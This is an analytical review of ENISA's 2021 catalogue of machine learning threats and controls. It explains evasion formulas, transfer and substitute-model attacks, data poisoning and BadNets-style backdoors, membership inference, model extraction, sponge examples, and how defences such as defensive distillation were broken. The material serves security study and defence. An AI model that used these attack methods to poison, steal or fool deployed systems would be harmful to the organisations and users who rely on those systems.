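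| Threat | Sub-threat | ENISA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | | Small changes to a model's inputs that cause large changes in its outputs |
| | Adversarial examples crafted in white or grey box conditions | The attacker has information about the model, such as its parameters, and uses it to build the altered inputs |
| Oracle | | Sending a model carefully chosen inputs and studying the outputs, to learn about the model or its training data or to prepare another attack |
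| Poisoning | | Altering data or the model to change the model's behaviour in a chosen direction |
| | Label modification | Corrupting the labels of training data |
| Model or data disclosure | | A leak of some or all information about the model |
| | Data disclosure | A leak of data that the algorithm handles |
| | Model disclosure | A leak of the model's internals, such as its parameter values |
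| Compromise of components | | Compromise of a component or development tool of the application |
| Failure or malfunction | | Failure of the application, for example through bad input or a handling error |
| | Human error | Mistakes by the people involved that make the application fail |
| | Denial of service | Data in the wrong format, or a "sponge example" built to take up computing time, stops the service |
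| | Unreported incident | A project team doesn't report a security incident although a policy requires it |

### Evasion

Training changes a model's parameters to make its error smaller. An attacker can use the same mathematics to change the input instead, making the error larger. ENISA compares the result to an optical illusion and gives the example of a driverless car that brakes suddenly because someone has projected images onto a house.

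Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple formula for such an input:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original input, *y* the right answer, θ the model's parameters and *J* the penalty for a wrong answer. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* contains one derivative for each number in the input, which measures how the penalty changes with that number. The sign function keeps only each derivative's sign, so the attack changes every number in the input by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the penalty.

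Suppose a linear classifier takes pictures of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and labels the picture "cat" if the score is above zero. A photograph of a cat scores 1.5. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.04 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.04. Each change lowers the score by only 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, but a thousand of them lower it by 2.0, or a little less if some pixels are too close to black or white to change by the full 0.04. The score drops to about −0.5, so the classifier no longer labels the photograph "cat".

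The shift equals ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so models with many inputs are easier to fool. With ten pixels, the same attack would move the score by only 0.02. The direction of each change also matters, because if the attacker brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.04 at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.04 × 0.05 × √1000, or 0.06.

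Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This change, a quarter of the brightness range, is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. In a photograph, an invisible change of 0.007 made a large image network give a different answer.

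Later evidence weighs against Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and if the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lay on different pieces, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The worked case is therefore exact for linear models but only a rough guide to deep networks, although the formula produces inputs that both misclassify.

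### Attacks on models the attacker can't see

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which an attacker has only in a white-box setting. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and a grey box is anything in between. ENISA's sub-threat covers white and grey boxes. Keeping a model secret doesn't rule out evasion, because an attacker can build the altered input on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

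Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how often pictures altered to fool one network also fool others. They took 100 photographs that five image networks all classified correctly and altered them to fool one network at a time. The altered pictures misled the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases, but made them give a particular wrong answer at most 4% of the time. When they altered pictures to fool four networks at once, the fifth gave the chosen answer in 11% to 46% of cases.

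They also sent 100 of these pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they didn't know. It gave irrelevant labels for 76 and labels close to the chosen one for 18. The researchers had to judge this by eye because Clarifai used different labels from theirs. The alterations were fairly large. Pictures with very small changes fooled the network they were made for but rarely fooled others.

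An attacker who can send inputs to the target can do better by building an imitation of it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them and returned only labels. Acting as the attacker, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then made a copy of each image, altered slightly in the direction that changed the substitute's output most, and had the service label the copies too. They did this six times, doubling the set each time, and ended with 6,400 images.

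The substitute recognised only 67% of test digits, yet adversarial examples built on it fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time. When the researchers started with 150 digits from the standard collection instead of their own drawings, the rate rose to 84.24%. The substitute evidently didn't have to be accurate, as long as its boundaries between digits were roughly the same as those of MetaMind's classifier. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version of the attack that needed only 800 queries and fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

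### Poisoning

ENISA's definition of poisoning covers attacks that make a model less accurate in general and attacks that plant a backdoor, which works only when the attacker wants it to. Changing labels is one way to do either, and ENISA lists it as a separate sub-threat.

Poisoned data can reduce accuracy. Suppose, for example, that the bank gives each payment a single risk value. Its 100 genuine training payments average 2 and its known frauds average 8. The bank sets its threshold midway, at 5, and treats anything above it as fraud. A criminal then adds 25 payments with a value of 12 to the training data, labelled as genuine. The average of the payments labelled genuine rises to (100 × 2 + 25 × 12) / 125 = 4, and the threshold moves to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. Frauds with values between 5 and 6 now pass as genuine.

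If the criminal could change only labels, he might relabel 25 typical frauds, each with a value of 8, as genuine. The average of the records labeled genuine would rise to 3.2 and the threshold to 5.6, if the remaining frauds still averaged 8. He has more influence per record when he can choose the values as well as the labels.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how large that advantage can be. A support vector machine separates two classes by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The researchers trained such machines on only 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, for example 7 and 1. To poison one, they copied an image of a 7, labelled it "1" and added it to the training data. They then changed its pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the machine's errors on a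 separate set of 500 images, and the 7 came to look more like a 1.

In the runs Biggio and colleagues describe, a single image of this kind raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a plain label change, which did much less damage. These figures describe a bad case for the defender, because one image in 100 is a noticeable share of the data and they assumed the attacker knew all the training data, an assumption they called generally unrealistic.

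The bank could discover such an attack by testing its model on payments it trusts, because the model would do worse. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model still does well on ordinary inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks only its accuracy before accepting it. In the paper's example, a dishonest trainer added copies of street-sign photographs with a small yellow square on each stop sign and labelled these signs "speed limit". The resulting network scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

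The backdoor also survived some retraining. When the researchers adapted a backdoored network from American to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the square. The square lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points in a network without the backdoor that was adapted in the same way. However, the researchers retrained only the last layers, which was a common shortcut. A small bank that adapts a larger bank's fraud model in this way could inherit a backdoor without handling any poisoned records.

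### Oracle attacks

Papernot and colleagues called their target an "oracle", by analogy with cryptography, because the attacker could get its label for any input but see nothing else. ENISA uses the word for a family of attacks and names three: membership inference, model inversion and model extraction.

Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which can itself be sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who finds that someone's record was in the data learns that the person has the disease. The attack works because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on, for instance by giving more confident answers.

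*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) turned that difference into an attack using "shadow models", which imitate the target. The attacker trains the shadow models on similar data, so he knows which records each was trained on. He then trains another model to distinguish their outputs for those records from their outputs for other records, and applies it to the target's outputs to infer whether a record was in the target's training data.

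The researchers tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 customers' shopping records. They measured precision, the share of records flagged as members that were members, and recall, the share of members that the attack found. Recall was close to 100% for both services. Median precision was 94% for the Google model and 74% for the Amazon model in its default setting. Guessing would have given a precision of 50%.

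Half of the records in the test were members, a proportion real attackers can't count on. With 94% precision and full recall, the attack wrongly flags about 6% of non-members. If one candidate record in a hundred were a member, about 14% of the flagged records would be members. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect that a particular patient is in the data is therefore much more dangerous than one who searches a whole city.

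In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's output to infer something about the input. Suppose an attacker knows the weights of the bank's fraud model from the earlier example. He sees that somebody's €900 purchase at an electronics shop scored 0.27, and wants to know whether the shop was abroad. A domestic purchase would have scored about 0.05, so the shop was abroad. The best measure of the attack's success is how much more often the attacker guesses the hidden detail correctly with the score than without it.

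Inversion can also reveal features typical of a whole class. Shokri and colleagues point out that the result isn't an actual training record, so inversion doesn't fit very well with ENISA's example of an oracle attack, in which someone retrieves training data from pairs of inputs and outputs. Shokri and colleagues also note that the attack can expose people who were never in the training data. If a model has learned that a visible trait goes with a genetic risk, it reveals something about everyone with that trait. No developer can prevent this entirely without making the model useless.

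Model extraction copies the model itself. For logistic regression, this takes only simple algebra. An attacker who sees the bank's score can recover *z*, the weighted sum used to compute it, as ln(score / (1 − score)). The model has four unknown numbers, and four queries are enough to find them. If every input is zero, the score is about 0.0025, so *z* is −6, which is *b*. If the attacker sets only the amount to 1, the score is about 0.12 and *z* is −2, so the weight for the amount is −2 − (−6) = 4. Two more queries give the other weights, 1.2 and 2.

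Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explained in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that copying a logistic regression with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 such queries. They measured success by how often the copy and the original gave the same answer. This differs from accuracy, since a perfect copy also repeats the original's mistakes. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, another online service. Copying a digit classifier at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree at BigML took 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Using only labels, without confidence scores, the researchers still reached more than 99% agreement for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

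Tramèr and colleagues also found that copying some models reveals training data, because those models store individual training examples as part of their parameters. ENISA's example of retrieved training data fits this case better. An attacker can also compute gradients on the copy and use them to prepare an evasion attack. Papernot and colleagues did something similar with MetaMind, so their experiment was an oracle attack followed by evasion. ENISA's definition allows for such sequences.

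### Oracle attacks and disclosure

ENISA lists oracle attacks separately from disclosure, even though a successful extraction discloses the model. In a footnote, it concedes that oracle attacks could count as a sub-threat of disclosure specific to machine learning, but explains that it separated the two to address the distinct features of each and give both "a fair representation".

The separation makes sense. Most of ENISA's examples of disclosure are ordinary leaks from causes such as poor access control, a mistake by the project team or a contractor's weak security. Such a leak can happen at any of the ten stages in the 2021 lifecycle, even before there is a model. ENISA assigns oracle attacks only to the last stage, monitoring, when the model is in use. The attacker may be a paying customer who only sends inputs and reads the answers, so a bank that looks only for stolen files or passwords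 would miss the attack.

ENISA's main example of disclosure is hard to tell apart from an oracle attack, though, because it describes a model whose outputs are so detailed that they reveal its configuration. Tramèr and colleagues exploited that kind of detail at Amazon. ENISA also lists "too much information about the model given in its outputs" as a vulnerability for both threats, so the bank's security team could reasonably file an extraction under either one. The distinction works if "oracle" means learning something by sending queries and "disclosure" means any other leak, but ENISA's main example of disclosure would then count as an oracle attack.

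### Sponge examples

A sponge example can slow down a model with a single input of ordinary size, whereas attackers usually bring down an online service by flooding it with requests. The attack works only if the amount of computation depends on the input. The bank's logistic regression does the same few multiplications for every payment, so no payment can slow it down.

Other models are more exposed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to increase the computation they do. A translation program produces its output piece by piece until it generates an end signal, so an input that delays the signal makes the program run longer. Object-detection software first proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them to remove duplicates. With 100 boxes there are 4,950 pairs to compare, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Some chips also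 save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attacker can look for inputs that produce few zeros inside the network. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip these zeros, so an image classifier running on one is less exposed.

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the attack in *Sponge Examples* (2020). A University of Cambridge abstract of the work reports that the inputs increased energy use by 10 to 200 times and worked on different kinds of processor. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), language models to which the researchers had full access used roughly 30 times as much energy and time. A single input also raised the response time of a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds. Sponge images were less practical because, as *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, they take a long time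 to compute and look artificial, which makes them easier to detect.

Later researchers found other targets and other ways to deliver the attack. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* presents sponge attacks on spiking neural networks, which save power by passing on short pulses only when needed. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that such a network uses more energy and time when its neurons receive more pulses, so an input that sets off more pulses increases both.

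*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to training. The poisoned models used more energy on every input, and the attacker needed to control only a few of the model's updates. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that raises energy use only when a trigger appears in the input, which makes it harder to notice. Both attacks fit ENISA's definition of poisoning because they change a model's behaviour in a direction the attacker chooses. Both can also cause denial of service, which ENISA lists under failure. Gu and colleagues avoid this overlap by recording separately which part of the computation an attack slows down and how the attacker delivers it.

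They also point out that a service doesn't necessarily fail when its model slows down. If the bank allows two seconds to check a payment, a model that takes 300 milliseconds instead of 10 causes no trouble. The same delay could be dangerous in a car that has to brake. The large multiples in the early experiments measure how much extra work an attacker can cause, but the harm depends on how much time the system has to spare. Staff who monitor only a model's accuracy may not notice the attack, because the answers can remain correct.

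### Compromised components, failures and mistakes

The remaining entries are closer to ordinary computer security. ENISA's example of a compromised component is an open-source library that developers used to build the model. If someone hid malicious code in it, the bank could train on clean payment data and still end up with a manipulated model. A downloaded model with a backdoor is a borderline case, because it is an outside component but ENISA lists the use of unsafe models as a vulnerability to poisoning.

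ENISA's example of failure or malfunction is an application that is regularly unavailable because its host's service is too unreliable for the business. ENISA leaves out models that aren't accurate enough for the situations in which they're used. A fraud model that misses half of all frauds because its designers chose poor features would therefore not count as this threat.

Human error includes using a model for something its makers never intended because nobody documented its limits. ENISA's table lists application failure only under deployment and monitoring, but lists two of its sub-threats, human error and unreported incidents, under all ten stages. According to the table, a clerk who mislabels payments during data collection commits a human error at a stage where application failure can't occur. This is probably because the table uses one set of stages for both the mistake, which happens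 early, and the failure, which happens later.

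## How the 2021 report matches controls to threats

In Annex B of the 2021 report, ENISA links each threat to the vulnerabilities that let it succeed, and each vulnerability to one or more of the 37 controls. Annex C gives examples of how to implement most of the controls. A bank worried about poisoning can therefore look up that threat and use the two annexes to find a technique to try.

### How ENISA compiled the lists

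ENISA first classified common machine learning algorithms, then selected threats and looked for the vulnerabilities behind them, and finally searched for controls. At each stage it drew on its literature review and consulted members of its own working group, so their approval wasn't an independent check.

ENISA took the ordinary security controls from ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards on managing information security, and from NIST 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US standards institute. It took the controls specific to machine learning mainly from research papers.

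ENISA calls the review systematic but doesn't explain where it searched or how it decided what to include. The reference list in Annex D has 232 entries, ranging from research papers to a post on a forum for data scientists. At least three papers appear twice, and more than 20 entries are about malware detectors. One title contains "ConnectioNIST 800-53 AI Applications", apparently because someone replaced every "nist" with "NIST 800-53", including the one in "connectionist".

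### The grid of algorithms

ENISA classified the algorithms to link threats to controls. This is sensible, because a defence designed for neural networks may not work for a decision tree. If the tables accounted for the type of algorithm, a team could skip the entries that don't apply to its model.

The grid sorts algorithms by domain (computer vision, language and speech, or "classic data science"), by type of data, and by learning paradigm, such as classification or clustering. Annex A also records whether people can explain an algorithm's decisions and whether it gives a probability with its answer. ENISA considers an algorithm fully explainable if a user can tell which inputs matter most overall and why the model gave a particular answer. The bank's logistic regression, for example, classifies structured data, is fully explainable, and gives a probability. Explainability is blank in 24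 rows, including all those for unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

ENISA says it identified 40 algorithms, but Annex A has 42 rows. Three of the rows, including gradient descent, are training methods rather than types of model. Excluding them would leave 39, so they don't explain the difference.

ENISA puts some algorithms in the wrong category. For example, it lists hidden Markov models under reinforcement learning, although they don't take actions or learn from rewards. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on hidden states. A bank might treat a card's status, "with its owner" or "stolen", as the hidden state and the payments as observations. The model consists of the probabilities of starting in each state, of moving between states and of seeing each observation in a given state. Mansouri, Sadeghimoghadam and Ghasemian Sahebi (2021), in *A New Algorithm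 for Hidden Markov Models Learning Problem*, the source ENISA cites, explain that the most common way to train a model λ is to maximise *P*(*O* | λ), the probability that it would produce the observed sequence *O*. If nobody has labelled the hidden states, this is unsupervised learning. ENISA may have confused hidden Markov models with Markov decision processes, which reinforcement learning uses.

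ENISA lists MobileNet, a family of small neural networks mostly used to classify images, under clustering. It lists EfficientNet, a similar network, under classification, although it cites the same paper for both. It also lists GPT-3, which generates text, as a classifier.

ENISA also confuses a model's confidence with its accuracy. If a model assigns a 95% probability to a picture showing a cat, ENISA calls this a "high accuracy classification". Accuracy normally means the share of answers that are right, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, as a neural network did when Goodfellow and colleagues gave it altered digits. The column needs a different name, but it is still useful because it shows which algorithms produce the kind of scores that helped Tramèr and colleagues copy models.

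These errors have little effect, because ENISA doesn't use the grid in Annex B. The report's executive summary says that its tables connect threats and controls to the classification, but they connect them only to lifecycle stages, apart from a note that label modification is specific to supervised learning. ENISA concludes that all the controls can apply to all algorithms, and that only their implementation may depend on the type of algorithm.

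That is true of broad measures such as restricting access, but it isn't much help with more specialised ones. Annex C's only technique for detecting adversarial examples is to add a small detector network to a neural network. Its only technique for checking a finished model for poisoning is STRIP, which ENISA describes for deep learning. Annex C therefore gives no suitable example of either control for the bank's logistic regression. With some effort, readers can sometimes find alternatives through Annex D, which tags many references by data type and learning paradigm, but a column for model type in Annex C would have been much easier to use.

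### The 37 controls

| Group | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | Give people only the access they need; document the model; keep an inventory of assets |
| Technical | 10 | Check software components for vulnerabilities; analyse risks; protect test environments |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | Train on adversarial examples; alter inputs slightly; hide confidence scores |

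The boundaries between the groups are loose. ENISA counts staff training and regular security reviews as specific to machine learning, but takes its examples of both from the ordinary standards. It counts removing suspicious training records as an ordinary technical control, although all its examples of this come from machine learning research.

ENISA also marks the lifecycle stages at which each control applies. Twenty-two of the 37 controls apply at all ten stages, so looking up a stage doesn't narrow the list much. The stage markings are more informative for the other 15. For example, a team has to choose at the design stage a model that resists transferred adversarial examples, and can hide confidence scores only once the model is in use.

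Some controls work against each other. ENISA recommends explainable models but warns that making decisions easier to understand can also make adversarial examples easier to build. It also recommends differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can affect the result, but warns that it can make a model perform much worse. An organisation therefore shouldn't apply all 37 controls by default, and ENISA advises choosing them in proportion to the risks of the particular application.

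### Following poisoning through the tables

Poisoning has one of the longest entries in Annex B, with 11 vulnerabilities and 13 controls. The table below paraphrases them and adds the main examples from Annex C.

| Vulnerability | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model is easy to poison | Choose a more resilient design | Bagging, TRIM |
| | Maintain security over time | Regular audits |
| | Assess the model's exposure | None |
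| Too little data to withstand poisoning | Enlarge the training set | Data augmentation |
| Poor management of access rights | Give each role only the access it needs | Separation of duties |
| Poor data management | Meet data security requirements | Data classification, leak prevention |
| No indicators of proper functioning | Define and monitor indicators | Dashboard |
| No thought given to possible attacks | Include machine learning in security training | Training sessions |
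| Use of uncontrolled data | Control all data the model uses | Data sanitisation, RONI, human review |
| Use of unsafe data or models | Use reliable sources | Review of connections to outside systems |
| No check for poisoning | Test the finished model for poisoning | STRIP |
| No detection of poisoned samples | Remove suspicious training records | Data sanitisation, RONI, human review |
| Weak access protection | Follow identity and access policies | Multi-factor authentication |

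The sub-threat of label modification adds one vulnerability, the use of unreliable sources for labels, and repeats the control on reliable sources.

Bagging means training several models on random samples of the data and combining their predictions, so that a few poisoned records don't influence all of the models equally. TRIM, a method for regression, repeatedly fits the model to the records with the smallest errors and ignores the rest.

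RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", tests whether a record makes the model worse. The simple fraud model from the poisoning example sets its threshold midway between the average genuine payment (2) and the average fraud (8). If the bank starts with ten trusted genuine payments, the threshold is 5. Adding one poisoned record of 12 raises the genuine average to 32/11, or about 2.9, and the threshold to about 5.45. The model now misses a known fraud of 5.2, so the bank rejects the record. If the bank had started with 100 genuine payments, the same record would have moved the threshold only to 5.05 and passed the test. RONI therefore works better when the bank tests each record by adding it to a small trusted set.

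A larger training set instead dilutes the poisoned records. In the original example, 25 poisoned records among 100 genuine payments moved the threshold from 5 to 6. With 1,000 genuine payments, they would have moved it only to about 5.12. But the only technique Annex C lists for enlarging the dataset is data augmentation. If the bank made ten altered copies of every record, it would copy the poisoned ones too, and the threshold would stay near 6. ENISA warns that the sources used to enlarge a dataset must be reliable, and notes that this control is meant more for attacks that reduce accuracy than for backdoors.

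STRIP is meant to find backdoors. The tester alters an input in various ways and watches how much the model's answers vary. If an image contains a backdoor trigger, the answer tends to stay the same whatever else changes. ENISA recommends running the test before a model goes into use and regularly afterwards, though it warns that the computation may take too long for large datasets. The test may also miss a backdoor before release, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may have no input that contains it.

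The examples from the ordinary standards often have little to do with poisoning. The examples for poor data management are mostly about preventing leaks, but poisoning damages integrity, not confidentiality. The only example for reliable sources is to review an inventory of connections to outside systems, which wouldn't help the bank decide whether to believe a customer who reports a fraud. ENISA's definition of the control is more useful because it has teams ask whether they trust the people who supplied the data and labels.

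Several of the vulnerabilities are just the absence of a control. The report matches "lack of control for poisoning" with a poisoning control and, under human error, "lack of documentation" with documentation requirements. This is like describing a bicycle's vulnerability as the lack of a hardened steel lock. "Pliers can cut the lock" would be more informative, because it shows how the theft would happen and allows for other solutions, such as a guarded bicycle park.

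### One control for sponge examples

For sponge examples, ENISA lists one vulnerability, the use of uncontrolled data, and one control, which is to control all data the model uses. The same entry covers data in the wrong format, and the control suits that problem well because its definition includes checking formats. But a sponge example can have a valid format. The definition also calls for checking content for anomalies, which might catch some sponge examples. However, the techniques in Annex C are for cleaning training data, and sponge examples arrive when the model is already in use.

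ENISA cites a paper by Shumailov and colleagues that contains a more direct defence. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they suggest stopping any computation that uses more than a set amount of energy. They also recommend designing real-time systems to cope with the slowest possible response and to fail safely. A bank that allows two seconds per payment could stop the model at that point and ask the customer to confirm the payment. None of the 37 controls sets such a limit. The closest suggestion in Annex C, under risk analysis, is to plan for the computing capacity the organisation needs.

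### Gaps and misprints

Four of the 37 controls have no implementation example: assessing the model's exposure, making it resilient to its environment, using federated learning, and choosing models to which adversarial examples transfer less easily. ENISA gives references for the last two. Federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data, is hard to set up from a one-paragraph definition.

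In the evasion entry of Annex B, ENISA lists a vulnerability in the column for controls. The entry "Lack of security process to maintain a good security level" of the components appears next to the use of a widely known model, which attackers can study. ENISA presumably meant the control on maintaining security over time, which it matches to that vulnerability elsewhere.

There seems to be another slip under data disclosure, where the report lists staff training as the control when a model's outputs reveal too much about it. In every other entry with this vulnerability, the control is to reduce the information the model gives. Under data disclosure, that control appears two lines further down, beside a vulnerability that ENISA printed twice.

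The treatment of incident detection is a more serious problem. ENISA defines this control well, as collecting suitable logs, setting up rules to detect attacks, and giving the response team what it needs to act. But none of the examples in Annex C helps detect an attack. They are a business continuity plan, a disaster recovery plan, backups and a public relations strategy, the same four that ENISA gives for cyber-resilience.

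Annex B also lists incident detection as a control only for evasion. It lists no detection control for oracle attacks, although unusual patterns of queries may be the only sign of such an attack. For the sub-threat of unreported incidents, it lists only staff training.

The original requirements are hard to look up from the 2021 report. For 21 controls, ENISA attributes the examples to ISO 27001/2 and NIST 800-53 without giving a clause or control number, or saying which of the standards an example comes from. A security officer who knows the standards can probably find the passages, but a data scientist would have to search several long documents.

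### The case for including ordinary controls

Of the 37 controls, 21 are organisational or technical measures that could be used for any software. ENISA included them because machine learning applications also face ordinary attacks, and a list of specialised measures alone would leave out some of the work needed.

An attacker who can log in to the bank's server can download the fraud model instead of using hundreds of queries to copy it. Ordinary controls can also stop attacks that are specific to machine learning. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes SkipSponge, a later attack that slows down a finished model by changing its parameters directly. Checking the training data would not reveal it, but access controls might keep the attacker away from the parameters. Prevention is especially important because Cinà and colleagues, who planted a similar slowdown during training, found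 that cleaning up the model afterwards may be too expensive for most users.

ENISA kept this approach in its 2023 framework, which combines ordinary security with measures for machine learning and for particular sectors. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of such frameworks, describes the framework's ordinary and machine learning controls as essential for any AI system.

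The weakness of the 2021 list is that many of the ordinary controls aren't adapted to machine learning. Eleven of the 21 definitions begin with some version of "As all applications" or "As any project". A bank that already follows ISO 27001 learns from them mainly that its existing rules cover its models. Data scientists may learn more because, as ENISA observes, security hasn't been a priority for many of them. The most useful definitions cover what is different about a model. The one on access rights, for instance, specifies that users who can submit inputs shouldn't be able to see the model's configuration.

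Ordinary controls also can't stop someone who uses only the access he is allowed. Access restrictions may prevent an employee from changing labels in the bank's training data, but they don't stop the criminal who reports his own legitimate purchases as fraudulent. To catch him, the bank has to examine the reports and how they affect the model.

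## What tests show about the machine learning controls

ENISA warned alongside its 2021 list that there is "no silver bullet" for attacks on machine learning, and that adaptive attackers, who know about a defence and adjust to it, may get past some controls. It also warned that researchers generally don't evaluate these controls in a standardised way, and that security often reduces performance. These general warnings are sound, but ENISA didn't say in Annex C which of the techniques had already failed. Two of them, defensive distillation and gradient masking, had publicly failed years before December 2021.

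### Adversarial training

ENISA recommends adding adversarial examples to the training data and assigns this control to the three data stages of the lifecycle. A fixed set of examples soon goes stale, though, because each one exploits the parameters the model had when someone made it. The stronger version creates new examples throughout training. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the research on such defences, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formula:

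min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the penalty *J* most without altering any input value by more than ε. In the outer part, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep this worst-case penalty low.

The cat classifier from the section on attacks illustrates the effect. It had 1,000 weights of 0.05 or −0.05, so changing every pixel by 0.04 could lower its score by 0.04 × 50 = 2. Suppose adversarial training leaves weights on only the 200 most informative pixels. The same attack then lowers the score by at most 0.4, so a cat picture that scored 0.9 would still score at least 0.5 and be classified as a cat. But the other 800 pixels also contained some information, so the new classifier will misclassify some unaltered pictures that the old one got right.

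Training also takes longer. If the program uses ten gradient steps to build each adversarial example, every training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Even testing takes so much computation that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the standard test images.

Many defences did better in their inventors' tests than in later ones. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART*, the original papers had often overstated accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is now the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks in that ranking change each colour value by at most 8/255,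 or about 3% of its range.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place for CIFAR-10. The network classifies about 74% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because two networks with the same architecture are in fifth and 43rd place.

These scores also apply only to the kind of change tested. Dai and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models, and *Auto-ART* reports that worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Adversarial training belongs on ENISA's list, but a developer therefore has to decide which changes to defend against. For the bank, a 3% limit would make little sense, since a fraudster can easily halve the amount of a purchase.

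ENISA also lists "randomisation" as a design that resists evasion, but it doesn't mention randomised smoothing, a version with a proven guarantee. In this method, which Cohen and colleagues developed, the program adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability *p*, no attacker can alter the result with a change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*). Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Spread evenly over 1,000 pixels, that is only 0.01 per pixel, a quarter of the change in the cat example.

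### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains a neural network twice. It relies on the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for each training image. An image labeled "seven" might get "80% seven, 20% one". A second network of the same size learns from these softer labels at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

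In the original evaluation of defensive distillation, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the method also worked against Goodfellow and colleagues' formula. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published the same month, Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and made a distilled network misread 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit of their choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image tested on distilled networks.

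Carlini and Wagner also explained why the earlier attacks had failed. During training, the second network learns to produce raw scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by *T*. They measured an average total size of 5.8 for the scores of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a distilled one. At temperature 1, such large scores push the probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1. With two classes, if the right one's score is 5 higher, the wrong one has a probability of about 0.7%. If it is 500 higher, the wrong one's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also becomes zero, so it gives no direction to an attack that follows it.

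The adversarial examples still exist, however, and the attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the raw scores by *T* again. Carlini and Wagner could also attack the distilled network without its gradient, by building adversarial examples on an unprotected network and using them against the distilled one.

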